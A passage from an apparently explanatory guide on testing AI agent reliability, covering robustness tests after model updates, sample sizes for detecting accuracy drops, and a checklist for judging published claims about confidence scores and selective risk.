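Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time and after each update. They tested their agents with simulated tool failures, renamed or reordered data fields, and five rewordings of each instruction. Most models handled the failures and changed fields well, but many were sensitive to rewording. These tests compare only success rates, but a developer can reuse them to check whether confidence falls along with success when an instruction is reworded or a tool starts to fail.

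After an update, the simplest check is to rerun a fixed set of tasks and compare coverage and selective risk at the old threshold. Small sets will miss serious changes. If 95% of accepted outputs used to be right and only 90% are now, it takes about 185 accepted outputs to detect the drop with 80% probability. The set also needs new tasks from time to time, because models may have been trained on the old ones.

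### Judging a published claim

1. Look for how the researchers decided what was right, and whether people checked a sample of confident failures and of outputs that passed.
2. Count the failures as well as the tasks. With fewer than about 50 of either successes or failures, an AUROC difference below 0.1 could easily be noise.
3. Find the error rate at a coverage that would be useful in practice. If the paper gives only ECE, the score may be unable to tell good outputs from bad.
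4. Convert relative gains into percentage points. A 50% improvement may be a rise from 4% to 6%.
5. Check that the comparison includes a constant guess, output length and a simple score with the same computing budget and labeled data.
6. See whether the researchers chose the score, prompt and threshold on separate data.
7. Compare results on single tasks with those on the mix, using one threshold for all.
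8. Note the exact model, prompt and tools, and how often the researchers repeated each run. If your own setup differs, treat the published threshold as a starting point and test it again.
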